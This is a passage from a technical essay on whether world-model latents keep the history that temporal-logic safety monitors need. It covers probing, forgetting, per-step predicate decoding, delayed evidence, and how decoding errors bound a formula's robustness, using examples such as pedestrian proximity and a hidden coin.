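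So a recurrent world model with nonlinear updates or input-dependent gates can hold the monitor state of a true-or-false formula. The theorems cover finite sets of symbols, not exact robustness values. Even when a model can hold the state, it may not do so reliably. StateBench also includes two pretrained language models with 7 billion parameters, one of them a hybrid whose recurrent layers can in theory track any finite automaton. Without training on the task, both reached only about 90% at the temporal-logic level.

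### What a good predictor may forget

In all the training experiments above, the correct answer depended on the history, so training penalized errors caused by forgetting it. A world model has a different training objective, usually predicting its next observations or latents, and that objective determines what the model needs to remember.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives the standard definition of a sufficient summary: it predicts the future as well as the entire history does. A belief over the hidden state of the world is a summary of this kind. Two histories may therefore share a latent, at no cost to prediction, whenever

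$$P(\text{future observations} \mid s_1, a) = P(\text{future observations} \mid s_2, a)\ \text{ for every sequence } a \text{ of future actions}$$

The monitor can merge two histories if every continuation leads to the same verdict after both. The predictor's condition for merging them need not agree with this one. If a past event affects later verdicts but not the model's future observations, a perfect predictor can discard the event and lose the monitor state as a result.

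Here is a small example. A lamp in a corridor flashes red or green with equal probability at step 1, and a robot must stay slow for the next three steps if the flash was red. Steps 2 to 4 look the same after either colour. At step 5 a door either opens or stays shut. A model that has forgotten the flash gives the door even odds, so it pays one bit of prediction error on average. How much it would save by remembering depends on what the door has to do with the lamp:

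| Chance that the door opens after green / after red | Bits saved by remembering the flash |
|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 |
| 55% / 45% | 0.007 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.53 |
| 100% / 0% | 1 |

The rule matters as much in the first row as in the last, but in the first row training doesn't reward the model for keeping the colour. In the second row the reward is so weak that the model may never learn to keep it, especially if the model must also predict thousands of pixels in the frames. The timing of the door also matters, because if it opened and shut at step 3 instead, the model could drop the flash after that, with one slow step still to go.

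Under the pedestrian rule, a model's incentive to remember a close encounter can depend on a single input. Suppose the training runs come from a driver who always obeys the rule. A recent close encounter then predicts that the vehicle will be slow, so remembering it helps a model that forecasts speed from images alone. Most world models for control also receive the driver's actions. If the model receives how hard the driver is accelerating, the encounter adds nothing to the forecast, and the latent may not retain it.

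A network can forget useless events without increasing its training loss, but it may still retain them. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested what happens in reinforcement learning. One of their tasks is a maze in which the agent sees a sign at the start that shows which way to turn at the far end. They trained several kinds of recurrent network to estimate the value of each action, and periodically estimated how much information the latents contained about the correct belief. During training, information about variables that mattered to the task rose, while information about irrelevant variables generally fell. Agents whose latents contained more of the relevant information earned higher returns. This is fairly direct evidence of forgetting, although the networks were learning action values, not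 predictions of images.

There is also good evidence that networks keep information they will need later. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a source that repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Some histories lead to the same best guess for the next bit but different best guesses for later bits. An ideal observer of this source passes through 36 distinct beliefs, which a linear map recovered from the transformer's activations. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched the true distances (R² of 0.95) but only loosely matched differences in next-bit predictions (R² of 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later bits. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer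 representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks contain the same structure in linear form.

In the transformer, though, Shai and colleagues found these beliefs only when they combined the activations of all layers, because the final layer had already lost part of them. This fits a theorem in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) that a transformer can predict every next token perfectly even when the vector it feeds to its output is not a sufficient summary of the past. A recurrent network, unlike a transformer, cannot look back at earlier inputs, so its latent must contain everything that later predictions need to stay optimal.

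Training can also encourage the latent to retain this memory. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) adds a term to the training loss that encourages the latent to encode chosen features in a form a linear probe can read. In experiments with a simple game, this made the player's height, velocity and rotation easier to decode. Those features describe the present, but using the monitor state as the probe's target should reduce forgetting. This would tie the model to the rules known at training time, so a new rule about a different past event might require retraining.

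### What probes have found so far

The largest comparison of latents with automaton states is in *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019). They generated about 500 random regular languages and built the smallest automaton for each, with up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a recurrent network on 1,000 strings to classify whether a string belongs to the language. Half of the strings belonged, and the rest were valid strings with characters swapped or shuffled until they no longer belonged. They then ran the same strings through the network and the automaton, and trained decoders to predict the automaton's current state from the network's current latent. This tests whether a monitor state can be decoded from a single latent when the inputs are clean symbols.

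Linear and nonlinear decoders showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy, and neither did especially well. Accuracy fell as the automata grew, and even a nonlinear decoder with more than enough parameters never fitted its training data perfectly, which suggests that some of the distinctions were missing from the latents.

Michalenko and colleagues therefore tried merging automaton states, each time choosing the pair whose merger raised decoding accuracy most. A few mergers usually brought accuracy to 90%, and the chosen mergers worked much better than random ones. The merged states tended to have something in common. In a language of simple email addresses, the first two states merged were ones in which the automaton reads a run of the letters a to d, in different parts of the address. In a language of dates, the mergers joined states that occur at the same position in the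 string.

This is consistent with the earlier result that an error-free recurrent latent must separate all monitor states, because the networks were not error-free on every possible string. They only had to reach a threshold of accuracy on samples, and merging two states causes no errors on a sample that contains no string for which the difference matters. Merging is a safety problem because the merged automaton accepts everything the original accepts and also some strings the original rejects. If "accept" means "the rule has held", the merged automaton misses violations.

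Recent work on world models is closer to applications with cameras and robots, but further from temporal-logic formulas. *LOCI* (2026) describes a video world model with a recurrent memory and tests whether a linear probe can read from that memory how far the camera has turned since the first frame, which depends on the whole history. On held-out trajectories, the probe reached an R² of 0.946, with a median error of 3.6 degrees. However, the model receives the camera's geometry as an input and needs it to draw places it returns to, so its memory would be expected to track rotation. R² was about 0.65 lower when the recurrent memory did not receive this encoding of the camera.

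*Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) uses a linear probe to classify sequences as free motion, collision or occlusion from the hidden state of a recurrent world model. The probe scored a perfect 1.000 for every model and random seed in the main comparison. This score is hard to interpret as memory, because a collision may have effects, such as a changed velocity, that are still present at the end of the sequence. A monitor could rely on those effects while they last, but the score is little evidence that the hidden state retains events that have no lasting effects.

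None of these studies of world models tests whether the value of a temporal formula, or its monitor state, can be read from a single latent. *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* (İsık, Aydin Gol and Cinbis, 2024) combines sequence models with temporal logic, but its transformers and Mamba models write a formula that fits a symbolic trace. It is still unknown whether ordinary world-model training preserves the memory a safety rule needs. Given the arguments above, the answer probably depends on the rule.

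### Testing for a past event

The test needs a target that depends on history. A longer version of the pedestrian rule provides one, in which the vehicle must stay slow for 20 steps after a close encounter instead of two. The probe must predict, from the latent at step t alone, whether a pedestrian was within 2 m at step t or in the 20 steps before. High accuracy on ordinary runs would be very weak evidence of memory, because past encounters can often be inferred from what is happening at step t.

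Pairs of histories with identical recent frames remove that problem. In one history the pedestrian comes within 2 m, and in the other the pedestrian stays just outside that distance. After that, both contain the same frames and actions. A simulator can produce such pairs by attaching the same ending to two different beginnings that arrive at the same visible state. If the visible states differed, the pedestrian might jump a metre between frames, which would itself be an event. The probe passes on a pair if it gives the higher score to the history with the encounter. Guessing gets 50%, and so does any method that sees only the shared frames.

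Real footage rarely contains such pairs. An easier control is to restart the trained network from a blank latent a few steps before the current one and see whether the probe gets worse. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) does something similar with language-model agents. It probes their hidden states for signs that they are about to need something from memory, then repeats the measurement with most of the history removed. It also compares the hidden states with surface features of the text, to check that the probe finds more than those features show.

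Several other comparisons help to explain a good score on ordinary runs:

| What the probe receives instead of the trained latent | What an equally good score would mean |
|---|---|
| The latest frame alone | The event is still visible, so the test needs no memory |
| The true current distance and speed | In these runs, the present predicates predict the past one |
| Latents from the same recurrent network with random weights | The architecture holds the event without any training |
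| The trained latents, with labels swapped between runs | The score reflects the mix of labels or overfitting |

The second row matters most for safety rules. Suppose again that the runs come from an obedient driver, who drives slowly after every encounter and fast at all other times. Speed alone then reveals whether there was an encounter, so a probe that reads speed will look like a perfect probe of memory. It will fail when a driver stays fast after encountering a pedestrian, which is the violation the monitor is meant to catch. The test runs must therefore include both violations and slow driving for unrelated reasons.

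A recurrent network with random weights is harder to beat than it sounds, because traces of recent inputs can survive in its latent for a while even without training. Reservoir computing uses this by training only a readout on top of such a network. If the random network does as well as the trained one, a monitor can still use the memory, but the memory is not a result of training. Shai and colleagues made a finer comparison by repeating their regression at several points during training, and saw the structure emerge gradually. When they shuffled the beliefs between inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error with shuffled targets, which makes models with different latents easier to compare.

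The test should report accuracy separately for each number of steps since the event. If most test cases involve recent events, an average can hide a memory that works for five steps and then fades. For the 20-step rule, accuracy at 20 steps matters most, because the reading at that point determines whether the vehicle may speed up. A "since" formula sets no limit on how long ago the event happened, so the test should go well beyond the lengths seen in training, where the StateBench transformers failed. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes similar tests, with cues that matter only much later and delays longer than any model's context window. It also proposes measuring false memories. In the pedestrian case, these would be latents from which the probe reads an encounter that never happened, and a monitor that relied on them would slow the vehicle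 unnecessarily.

Plain accuracy is misleading here because close encounters are rare. If there was a recent encounter at only 5% of steps, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a similar imbalance in its labels and reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It also puts all the hidden states from one reasoning chain in either the training set or the test set, because they are very similar to each other. Neighbouring steps of a drive are also very similar, so with a random split over steps, a probe could identify the run and output the label it learned for that run. Each run should therefore be entirely in one set, and both halves of each pair should be in the same set.

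The probe should be small. The probes in *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026), which read the positions of coloured blocks from a model's memory, have about 7 million parameters per colour. A probe that large can find information that is hard to extract, but it may also do much of the computation that the test is meant to attribute to the latent. Michalenko and colleagues gained nothing from nonlinear decoders, so a linear probe is a reasonable start, with a small nonlinear one as a check.

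A probe should also have no memory of its own. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* includes a probe that receives the last three latents together, for a model whose latents describe a short window of frames. This is sensible for recovering the present physical state. But for the original pedestrian rule, which has a horizon of two, the same probe could decode the distance from each latent and take the smallest. It would succeed even if every latent came from a single frame and contained no history. A recurrent probe would have the same advantage for rules of any length. Both are forms of per-step decoding with a learned monitor on top. They may make good monitors, but their success does not show that the latest latent contains information about the past.

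A probe that scores 50% on the pairs doesn't prove that the latent has lost the event, because a better probe might have succeeded. Another check, which needs no probe, is to measure the distance between the two latents over the shared frames. If the recurrent network has no random sampling, then once the two latents are identical, no decoder can recover the event during the rest of the shared frames. If the distance shrinks without reaching zero, the event is still recoverable in principle. Comparing the distance with the change that ordinary camera noise causes in a latent is then useful, because a much smaller difference may be readable in a simulator but lost on a real vehicle.

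## Whether decoding the atomic predicates at every step is enough

Per-step decoding makes forgetting harmless, because an external program stores what the world model may later drop. The argument that this is enough has four premises:

1. A formula's value at step t is a function of the trace up to t.
2. A decoder can recover every atomic predicate at a step from the latent of that step.
3. An external monitor stores the decoded values.
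4. The steps are close enough together to show everything the rule is about, and the record goes back as far as the formula looks.

### The proof

Let $h_k(s)$ be the robustness of atomic predicate k at step s, and let $g_k$ be a decoder with $g_k(z_s) = h_k(s)$ for the latent $z_s$. Then the decoded values up to step t determine the robustness of every past-time formula at t. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. For an atomic predicate, the claim follows from the definition of $g_k$. If the claim holds for φ and ψ at every step, it also holds for "not φ", "φ and ψ" and "φ or ψ", whose robustness depends only on that of φ and ψ at the same step. It also holds for "once", "historically" and "since", whose robustness is computed from minima and maxima of values at the current and earlier steps, which the decoded values up to t determine.

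For the pedestrian rule, the function this induction produces is the robustness formula with decoded distances and speeds in place of true ones. Hoxha and colleagues prove the result only for formulas with bounded windows and no "since", and only for steps where the record already covers the longest horizon. One of their monitors relies on this result. Its encoder receives only four frames, but its formulas look back up to 16 steps, so a buffer outside the network must supply the rest. The buffer holds only 119 numbers, for seven predicates over 17 steps.

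The proof assumes exact decoding. Errors at single steps can spread through a formula, and how they spread needs separate analysis. But some of the proof's premises can fail even with the best possible decoder.

The first premise holds because temporal logic defines a formula's value that way. Storing the entries takes little memory, but some can go missing. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) gives the examples of networks that lose messages and real-time systems that skip some monitoring to meet their deadlines. A monitor that treats the remaining entries as the complete record can miss a violation or report one that never happened. In the pedestrian trace, suppose the entry for step 2 is lost and the monitor treats the entries on either side as consecutive. At step 4, the last three entries are then those for steps 1, 3 and 4. The smallest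 value of d − 2 among them is 1.0, so the monitor misses the violation. A missing entry therefore has to stay in the record as an unknown value.

### When the latent does not determine the predicate

The premise that the atomic predicates can be decoded at every step is the one most likely to fail. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* gives an example in which the hidden variable is temperature. A robot arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a safety filter, which replaces planned actions that it predicts to be unsafe, should lift the pan before the wax gets hotter than 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it received colour and infrared images, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials when it received only colour images.

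According to a linear probe on the encoded images, the colour image removed an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, and the infrared image removed 80%. Accuracy again showed a much smaller difference (87% against 97%). The probe read one encoded image at a time, so a recurrent latent could in principle do better by tracking how long the pan has been on the hotplate. However, the filter used a recurrent world model and still failed.

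The same study then trained a third model to predict infrared images from colour images alone. The probe did no better than before, but the filter now lifted the pan in all 20 trials, at widely varying temperatures and usually earlier than the filter with infrared input. Better behaviour is therefore not evidence that the predicate has become readable from the latent state.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how cautious a filter must be when latents are ambiguous. They group cases with similar latents and actions into cells. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe cases, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the safe cases to refuse the unsafe ones. The overlap is the share of all safe cases that lie in these mixed cells. Such a filter must therefore refuse at least this share of the safe cases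 if it accepts none of the unsafe cases in the data.

In their experiment, a ball moves through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and velocity. They compared three latents and, for each, also trained an ordinary classifier without cells, setting its threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. To test directly for information about the block's position, they built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in that position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

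| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions the classifier refused | Scene pairs it told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 0% |
| World model trained with safety labels as well | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 10% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 86% |

All three encoders received images that showed the block, but the ordinary world model gave the two scenes of a pair almost identical latents. A better probe would hardly help, because the encoder has already discarded the difference. The filter on this model accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. The 2% error rate is lower because it averages over all unsafe actions. The results come from one maze, and the first two rows from one training run each, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other settings.

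Under a temporal rule, one ambiguous step can lead to more than one refused action. Suppose a monitor treats every ambiguous step as a close encounter. At ten frames per second, one ambiguous frame every two seconds would then keep the vehicle slow permanently under the 20-step version of the pedestrian rule.

### A coin that shows its result late

Some predicates are hidden when they matter and become clear afterwards. In the same study of partially observable constraints, a robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. The camera cannot show whether the bottle was full until rice comes out, so a filter with only a camera has to be cautious. After calibration to the same target rate of spills, this filter allowed the pouring motion in 18% of trials with an empty bottle, and a filter that also had a touch sensor allowed it in 60%.

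A coin gives the simplest case. At step 1 a machine flips a coin inside a closed box. At step 2 it has removed the coin, and a screen shows the result. The atomic predicate is "a coin in the box shows heads", and the formula is "once heads". These are the best possible readings:

| Reading | If the coin landed heads | If it landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| From the latent at step 1: heads now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
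| From the latent at step 2: heads now | 0 | 0 |
| From the latent at step 2: heads one step ago | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows show the readings that per-step decoding gives the external monitor. They are the same in both columns, so no program that receives only these readings can determine whether the formula holds, however much it stores. The latent at step 2 does determine this if it contains what the screen shows. This does not contradict the proof, because the latent at step 1 does not determine the predicate at step 1.

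The difference is between estimating a state when it occurs and revising the estimate later. Statisticians call the first filtering and the second smoothing. With $o_1$ and $o_2$ as the observations at the two steps,

$$P(\text{heads}_1 \mid o_1) = 0.5, \qquad P(\text{heads}_1 \mid o_1, o_2) = 1 \text{ or } 0$$

Per-step decoding stores only the first of these. The probe's reading of 0.5 was correct at the time, and a better probe could not have improved on it. The error comes from still using that reading after step 2.

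The same thing can happen on the road. Suppose a van hides a pedestrian at step 2, and at step 3 the pedestrian comes into view 2.4 m away, walking away from the vehicle at about 1 m per step. That distance counts as far, but the walking speed implies that the pedestrian was about 1.4 m away one step earlier. A monitor that receives only the readings "unknown, far" cannot use this information, but a probe for "near one step ago" could. Revising the earlier reading can also lift a restriction. If the view clears and nobody could have been near, a cautious monitor can drop the two slow steps it had required.

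Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, reach the same conclusion in reinforcement learning. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks the atomic predicates and outputs rewards, so its state corresponds to a monitor state. They compared three ways to estimate that state: predicting each predicate at every step and advancing the automaton, doing the same with probabilities, and predicting the automaton state directly from the history. All three can give the correct belief about the automaton state when the environment is fully observed, but only direct prediction can when it is partially observed. All three predictors may use the entire history so far, so forgetting does not explain why the first two fail.

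### How a monitor can revise its record

An external monitor can handle the coin if it tracks the hidden state of the world and the monitor state as a pair. Li and colleagues prove that an agent whose reward depends on uncertain predicates faces an ordinary partially observed problem in which such pairs are the states. Let x be the hidden state, L(x) the predicates that hold in it, q the monitor state and δ the monitor's transition rule. The belief over pairs then follows

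$$b_t(x, q) \;\propto\; P(o_t \mid x) \sum_{x',\,q' :\; \delta(q',\,L(x)) = q} P(x \mid x')\; b_{t-1}(x', q')$$

The monitor moves every possible pair of coin state and monitor state forward one step, then reweights the pairs by how likely each one makes the new observation. After the flip there are two pairs with probability 0.5 each, "heads, and heads has occurred" and "tails, and heads has not occurred". When the screen shows heads, the second pair's probability drops to zero, which also rules out the monitor state "heads has not occurred". If the monitor instead stored separate probabilities for the coin and for its own state, the observation would correct only the coin's probability.

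This method is older than learned world models. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) traces it to Stoller and colleagues, who used a hidden Markov model of a program to fill in parts of the trace that the monitor had skipped to save computing time. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) reports that the original algorithm was still slow over long sequences of gaps because it required many matrix multiplications. The method also needs transition and observation probabilities, which a learned world model represents only implicitly.

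A second approach needs no probabilities. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a monitor that stores an unknown value as a symbol and uses later observations to constrain it. In the paper's example, the last three readings of a processor's load must add up to at most 15. The first reading is missing but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. A monitor that updates a running sum with intervals adds the unknown value and later subtracts it as if it were a different number. At the fourth step it gets a sum between 12 and 20, so it can't tell whether the sum exceeds 15. With a symbol, the unknown value cancels, the sum is exactly 16, and the monitor reports a violation.

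For the coin, the monitor would store "once heads" as an unknown h at step 1 and resolve it at step 2. This requires a probe that reads the screen and an explicit assumption that the screen shows heads exactly when the coin landed heads. Kallwies and colleagues show that for true-or-false values, such a monitor can reach every conclusion the full record would allow while using a fixed amount of memory. For specifications that mix truth values with linear arithmetic, no fixed amount is enough in general, so a practical monitor has to accept some loss of precision. Still, in their tests on heart-rate recordings, the symbolic monitor gave precise results again after a stretch of unknown values, while interval methods did not recover from even a short one.

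A monitor that reasons from assumptions should be able to detect when they are wrong. The monitor in Tian's *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (2022) gives a definite verdict only if that verdict holds for every complete trace that fits both the observations and the assumptions. If no trace fits both, the monitor reports that the system no longer matches its model.

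A learned decoder can also revise earlier readings by outputting the predicates for the whole window at every step and overwriting the old values. Hoxha and colleagues describe this interface, which in their setting would mean predicting 119 numbers from each latent instead of seven. This approach works only if the latent contains the later evidence and enough of the past to interpret it, so forgetting is a problem here too.

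### When later evidence comes too late, or never

Revision is possible only if something observable depends on the hidden event. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, states the condition as a formula in a logic with an operator for knowledge: always, if φ holds, then eventually the observer knows that φ held at some time in the past. Systems that meet this condition are called diagnosable. In Bollig's examples a system outputs p at every step as long as nothing goes wrong, and the observer cannot see an error directly:

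| What the observer sees if an error occurs | When the observer can know of it |
|---|---|
| A blank at the step of the error, then p forever | immediately |
| p at that step and the next, then r forever | two steps later |
| p for any finite number of steps, then r forever | eventually, with no limit on the delay |
| p forever | never |

Per-step decoding is enough for the case in the first row. The cases in the second and third rows need revision, and nothing helps in the fourth. Any finite delay is acceptable when logging violations, but preventing one requires evidence while the rule still restricts the vehicle. For example, the pedestrian rule requires the vehicle to stay slow for two more steps after a close encounter, so evidence that arrives three steps later is too late.

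*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that an encoder can put a simple physical system in the last row. A cart balances a pole and must not leave its track, but the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the control force but not on the cart's position. In two simulated runs with the same pole and different carts, the latents and control inputs were identical, but the carts crossed opposite ends of the track after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds. No monitor that receives only latents and inputs can distinguish these runs, even with unlimited memory. Discarding the cart's position also does not make the latents harder to predict, so the usual warning sign is missing.

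If the hidden quantity does influence the latent, it may be recoverable. In their simplest example, the latent z changes at the rate u + cx, where u is the known control input and x is hidden, so that

$$x = \frac{\dot z - u}{c}$$

Dividing by c also scales any error in the measured rate by 1/c. When the influence is weak (c is small), the estimate of x is therefore nearly useless in practice, even though x is recoverable in theory.

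### Between the frames, before the start, outside the vocabulary

Even perfect readings describe only the sampled moments. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that sampling makes "always" too lenient and "eventually" too strict. A monitor misses a pedestrian who steps close and back between two frames, and it does not count a visit to the goal between samples. For planning, they evaluate the formula at the finer time steps that the vehicle simulation already computes, but a camera monitor has no images from between its frames.

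A limit on speed can partly replace them. If the distance changes by at most L metres per second and two frames are Δ seconds apart, then between readings $d_1$ and $d_2$ the distance cannot have fallen below

$$\frac{d_1 + d_2 - L\Delta}{2}$$

because falling further and returning would have taken too long. With L = 5 and ten frames per second, two readings of at least 2.25 m rule out an encounter within 2 m. With one frame per second, both readings would have to be at least 4.5 m. This works for a single distance threshold, but general guarantees are harder to get. Furia and Rossi (2009), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, study when sampled traces preserve the meaning of a continuous-time formula, and their main results cover only formulas without nested temporal operators.

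Another option is to define the predicate over the whole interval since the last step, as the labels in the maze experiment are. Each action there lasts five simulator steps and is labeled unsafe if the ball touches a wall at any point, even if the ball is clear of the wall by the end. This definition covers events between steps, but the decoder must then recover them from the latent at the end of the interval.

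A late start creates a gap at the beginning of the record. In the pedestrian trace, the first two windows contained only the steps that existed. This is correct if the run began at step 1, but a monitor that someone switches on in the middle of a drive may have missed an encounter just before. It should begin with every state it could be in: "clear", "near now" and "near one step ago". After two steps with the pedestrian far and the vehicle slow, all three have become "clear", and the monitor can continue normally. (It still cannot say whether the rule was broken before it started.)

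The school-bus duty has no such fixed waiting time. A monitor that starts beside a stopped bus must wait until it observes passengers getting off or the bus releasing the traffic. Restarting a monitor after it has reported a violation also loses information from earlier observations, so Tian's monitors can begin a new evaluation while keeping what they have already inferred. A recurrent latent may help if the world model was already running, because it could still contain information about passengers that the new monitor never recorded.

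Finally, the record covers only the predicates that someone thought to decode. The emergency-vehicle rule has an exception for drivers who follow an officer's directions. A monitor without a decoder for "an officer is directing traffic" might treat that predicate as always false, and would then report drivers for obeying the officer. The study with the wax and the rice distinguishes known unknowns, which a designer has listed and can track with a stated uncertainty, from unknown unknowns, which are absent from the learned state. A missing predicate is worse than an ambiguous one because nothing in the monitor's output indicates a problem.

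Storing the latents along with the decoded values helps when a new rule arrives during a run, because a new probe can then read the rule's predicates from past steps, provided the latents contain them. In the setting of Hoxha and colleagues, the latents have 128 coordinates, so storing 17 steps takes only 2,176 numbers.

### Neither kind of decoding implies the other

Even with the same four-frame encoder, decoding the predicates at every step can detect violations that decoding only the latest latent misses. If a robot came too close to a pedestrian ten steps ago and the last four frames look exactly as they would after a safe pass, the buffer contains evidence of the violation but the latest latent does not.

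The coin example shows the reverse, since the latest latent determines whether the coin landed heads but the per-step readings do not. A high score for one kind of decoding is no evidence about the other, so a test has to measure each separately. A monitor that keeps the latents themselves can read the old clearance from an old latent and the coin's result from the newest one, as long as it has probes for past predicates as well as present ones.

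## How errors at single steps change the formula's value

With exact readings, a monitor can compute the value of every past-time formula, but probes make mistakes. Suppose a probe labels the pedestrian "near" or "far" correctly at 99% of steps, and its errors are independent. The probability that 100 readings in a row are all correct is then $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. At ten frames per second, 100 readings cover only ten seconds. A wrong reading can make the verdict wrong, depending on the formula and on what really happened.

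### True-or-false readings

Take the formula "once near", which a monitor evaluates at the end of those 100 steps:

| What really happened | Correct value | What makes the monitor wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian was never near | false | any false "near" | 0.63 |
| The pedestrian was near at one step | true | missing that step, with no false "near" elsewhere | 0.004 |
| The pedestrian was near at ten steps | true | missing all ten, with no false "near" elsewhere | less than $10^{-20}$ |

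A single false "near" reading is enough to make "once near" true, but a missed "near" makes it false only if the probe reads "far" at every other step so far. (The 0.004 is partly due to luck, because when the probe misses the encounter, a false "near" at another step still makes the verdict right 63% of the time.) "Historically far" is the negation of "once near", so it goes wrong in the same cases. A long "always" requirement that the world satisfies is therefore easily misjudged as violated, whereas a violation that lasts for many steps is hard to miss.

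Errors do the most damage when the monitor can't undo them. Suppose a car drives legally at speed on an empty road, and the monitor tracks whether the pedestrian rule has held at every step so far. A single false "near" moves the monitor to "violated", where it stays for the rest of the drive. An hour has 36,000 frames at ten per second, so keeping the chance of a false alarm below 1% per hour requires fewer than one false "near" in about 3.6 million frames. If the monitor instead checks whether the rule holds at the current step, each false "near" causes three wrong verdicts and then drops out of the window. With a false "near" in 1% of frames, about 3% of the verdicts are wrong, which is undesirable but leaves the monitor usable.

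A "since" formula lies between these cases, because an error lasts until the next event that resets the formula. After the last child has got off the school bus, one false reading of "released" makes the monitor drop the driver's duty to wait, and no later reading restores it. If the bus then stands for a minute and 1% of readings are false, the monitor drops the duty too early with probability 0.998. Requiring three "released" readings in a row would cut this to about 0.0006 and add only 0.2 seconds of delay. However, that figure assumes independent errors, and glare that causes a false reading in one frame will probably cause one in the next two.

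If being near a pedestrian is rare, a detector with 99% accuracy can also be wrong in far more than 1% of its "near" readings. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated office, where 2 of the 108 cells in a grid contain a coffee machine. The detector is right 99% of the time both in cells with a machine and in cells without one. When it reports a machine, the probability that one is there is only 0.65, because it can give false alarms in so many empty cells. Close encounters with pedestrians are rare too, so a monitor for them has the same problem.

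The same study gives evidence that errors build up over time. In one experiment, an agent had to fetch coffee and take it to an office, and all the relevant detectors were noisy. The experimenters' handwritten automaton for this task allowed a direct jump to "finished" if coffee and office were detected together. The small probability of a false jump at each step accumulated over the episode and could end the episode too early. This probability accumulated more slowly in an automaton that the agent had learned from its own noisy experience, and the agent did better with that automaton. When several automata describe a task reasonably well, the one that is exactly right for perfect readings may therefore not be the best for noisy ones.

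### How far the robustness can be off

Robustness behaves better. Let e be the largest difference between decoded and true robustness over all the atomic predicates and steps that the formula uses. Then the formula's decoded robustness $\hat\rho$ and its true robustness $\rho$ satisfy

$$|\hat\rho - \rho| \le e$$

The proof is again by induction on the structure of the formula. For an atomic predicate, the claim is the definition of e. "Not" changes both signs, which leaves the size of the difference the same. For "and", let a and b be the true values of the two parts, and let $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ be the decoded values, each within e of the truth. Then

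$$\min(\hat a, \hat b) \le \hat a \le a + e \quad\text{and}\quad \min(\hat a, \hat b) \le \hat b \le b + e$$

so $\min(\hat a, \hat b) \le \min(a, b) + e$. Swapping the true and decoded values gives the inequality in the other direction. "Or" works the same way with maxima. The temporal operators only take minima and maxima over more values, so the argument covers them too.

*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) extends these inequalities to continuous time, where a window contains infinitely many values. *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) and *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) both prove the general result that robustness is Lipschitz, meaning that changing the signal by at most δ changes the robustness by at most a constant times δ. The constant for "and" or "or" is the larger of the two parts' constants, so it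 doesn't grow with nesting or longer windows.

How much a state error changes the value of an atomic predicate depends on the predicate. An error of 0.1 m in distance changes $d - 2$ by 0.1 m. An error in speed can have a larger effect if the predicate contains the braking distance $v^2/(2|a|)$. At 20 m/s with a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², each 0.1 m/s of error in speed changes the braking distance by about 0.25 m.

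If e is known, a decoded robustness above e proves that the formula holds, and one below −e proves that it fails. Anything in between is undecided. Suppose the numbers in the pedestrian trace are decoded values, with distances within 0.3 m of the truth and speeds within 0.05 m/s. The bound e is then 0.3. A monitor can also carry a separate interval for each reading through the minima and maxima:

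| Step | Decoded robustness | Range from the single bound | Range from separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.8 to −0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 |

Both methods detect the violation at step 4. The single bound leaves steps 2 and 3 undecided because it applies the error in distance to a verdict that depends on speed. The separate intervals give a verdict at all five steps.

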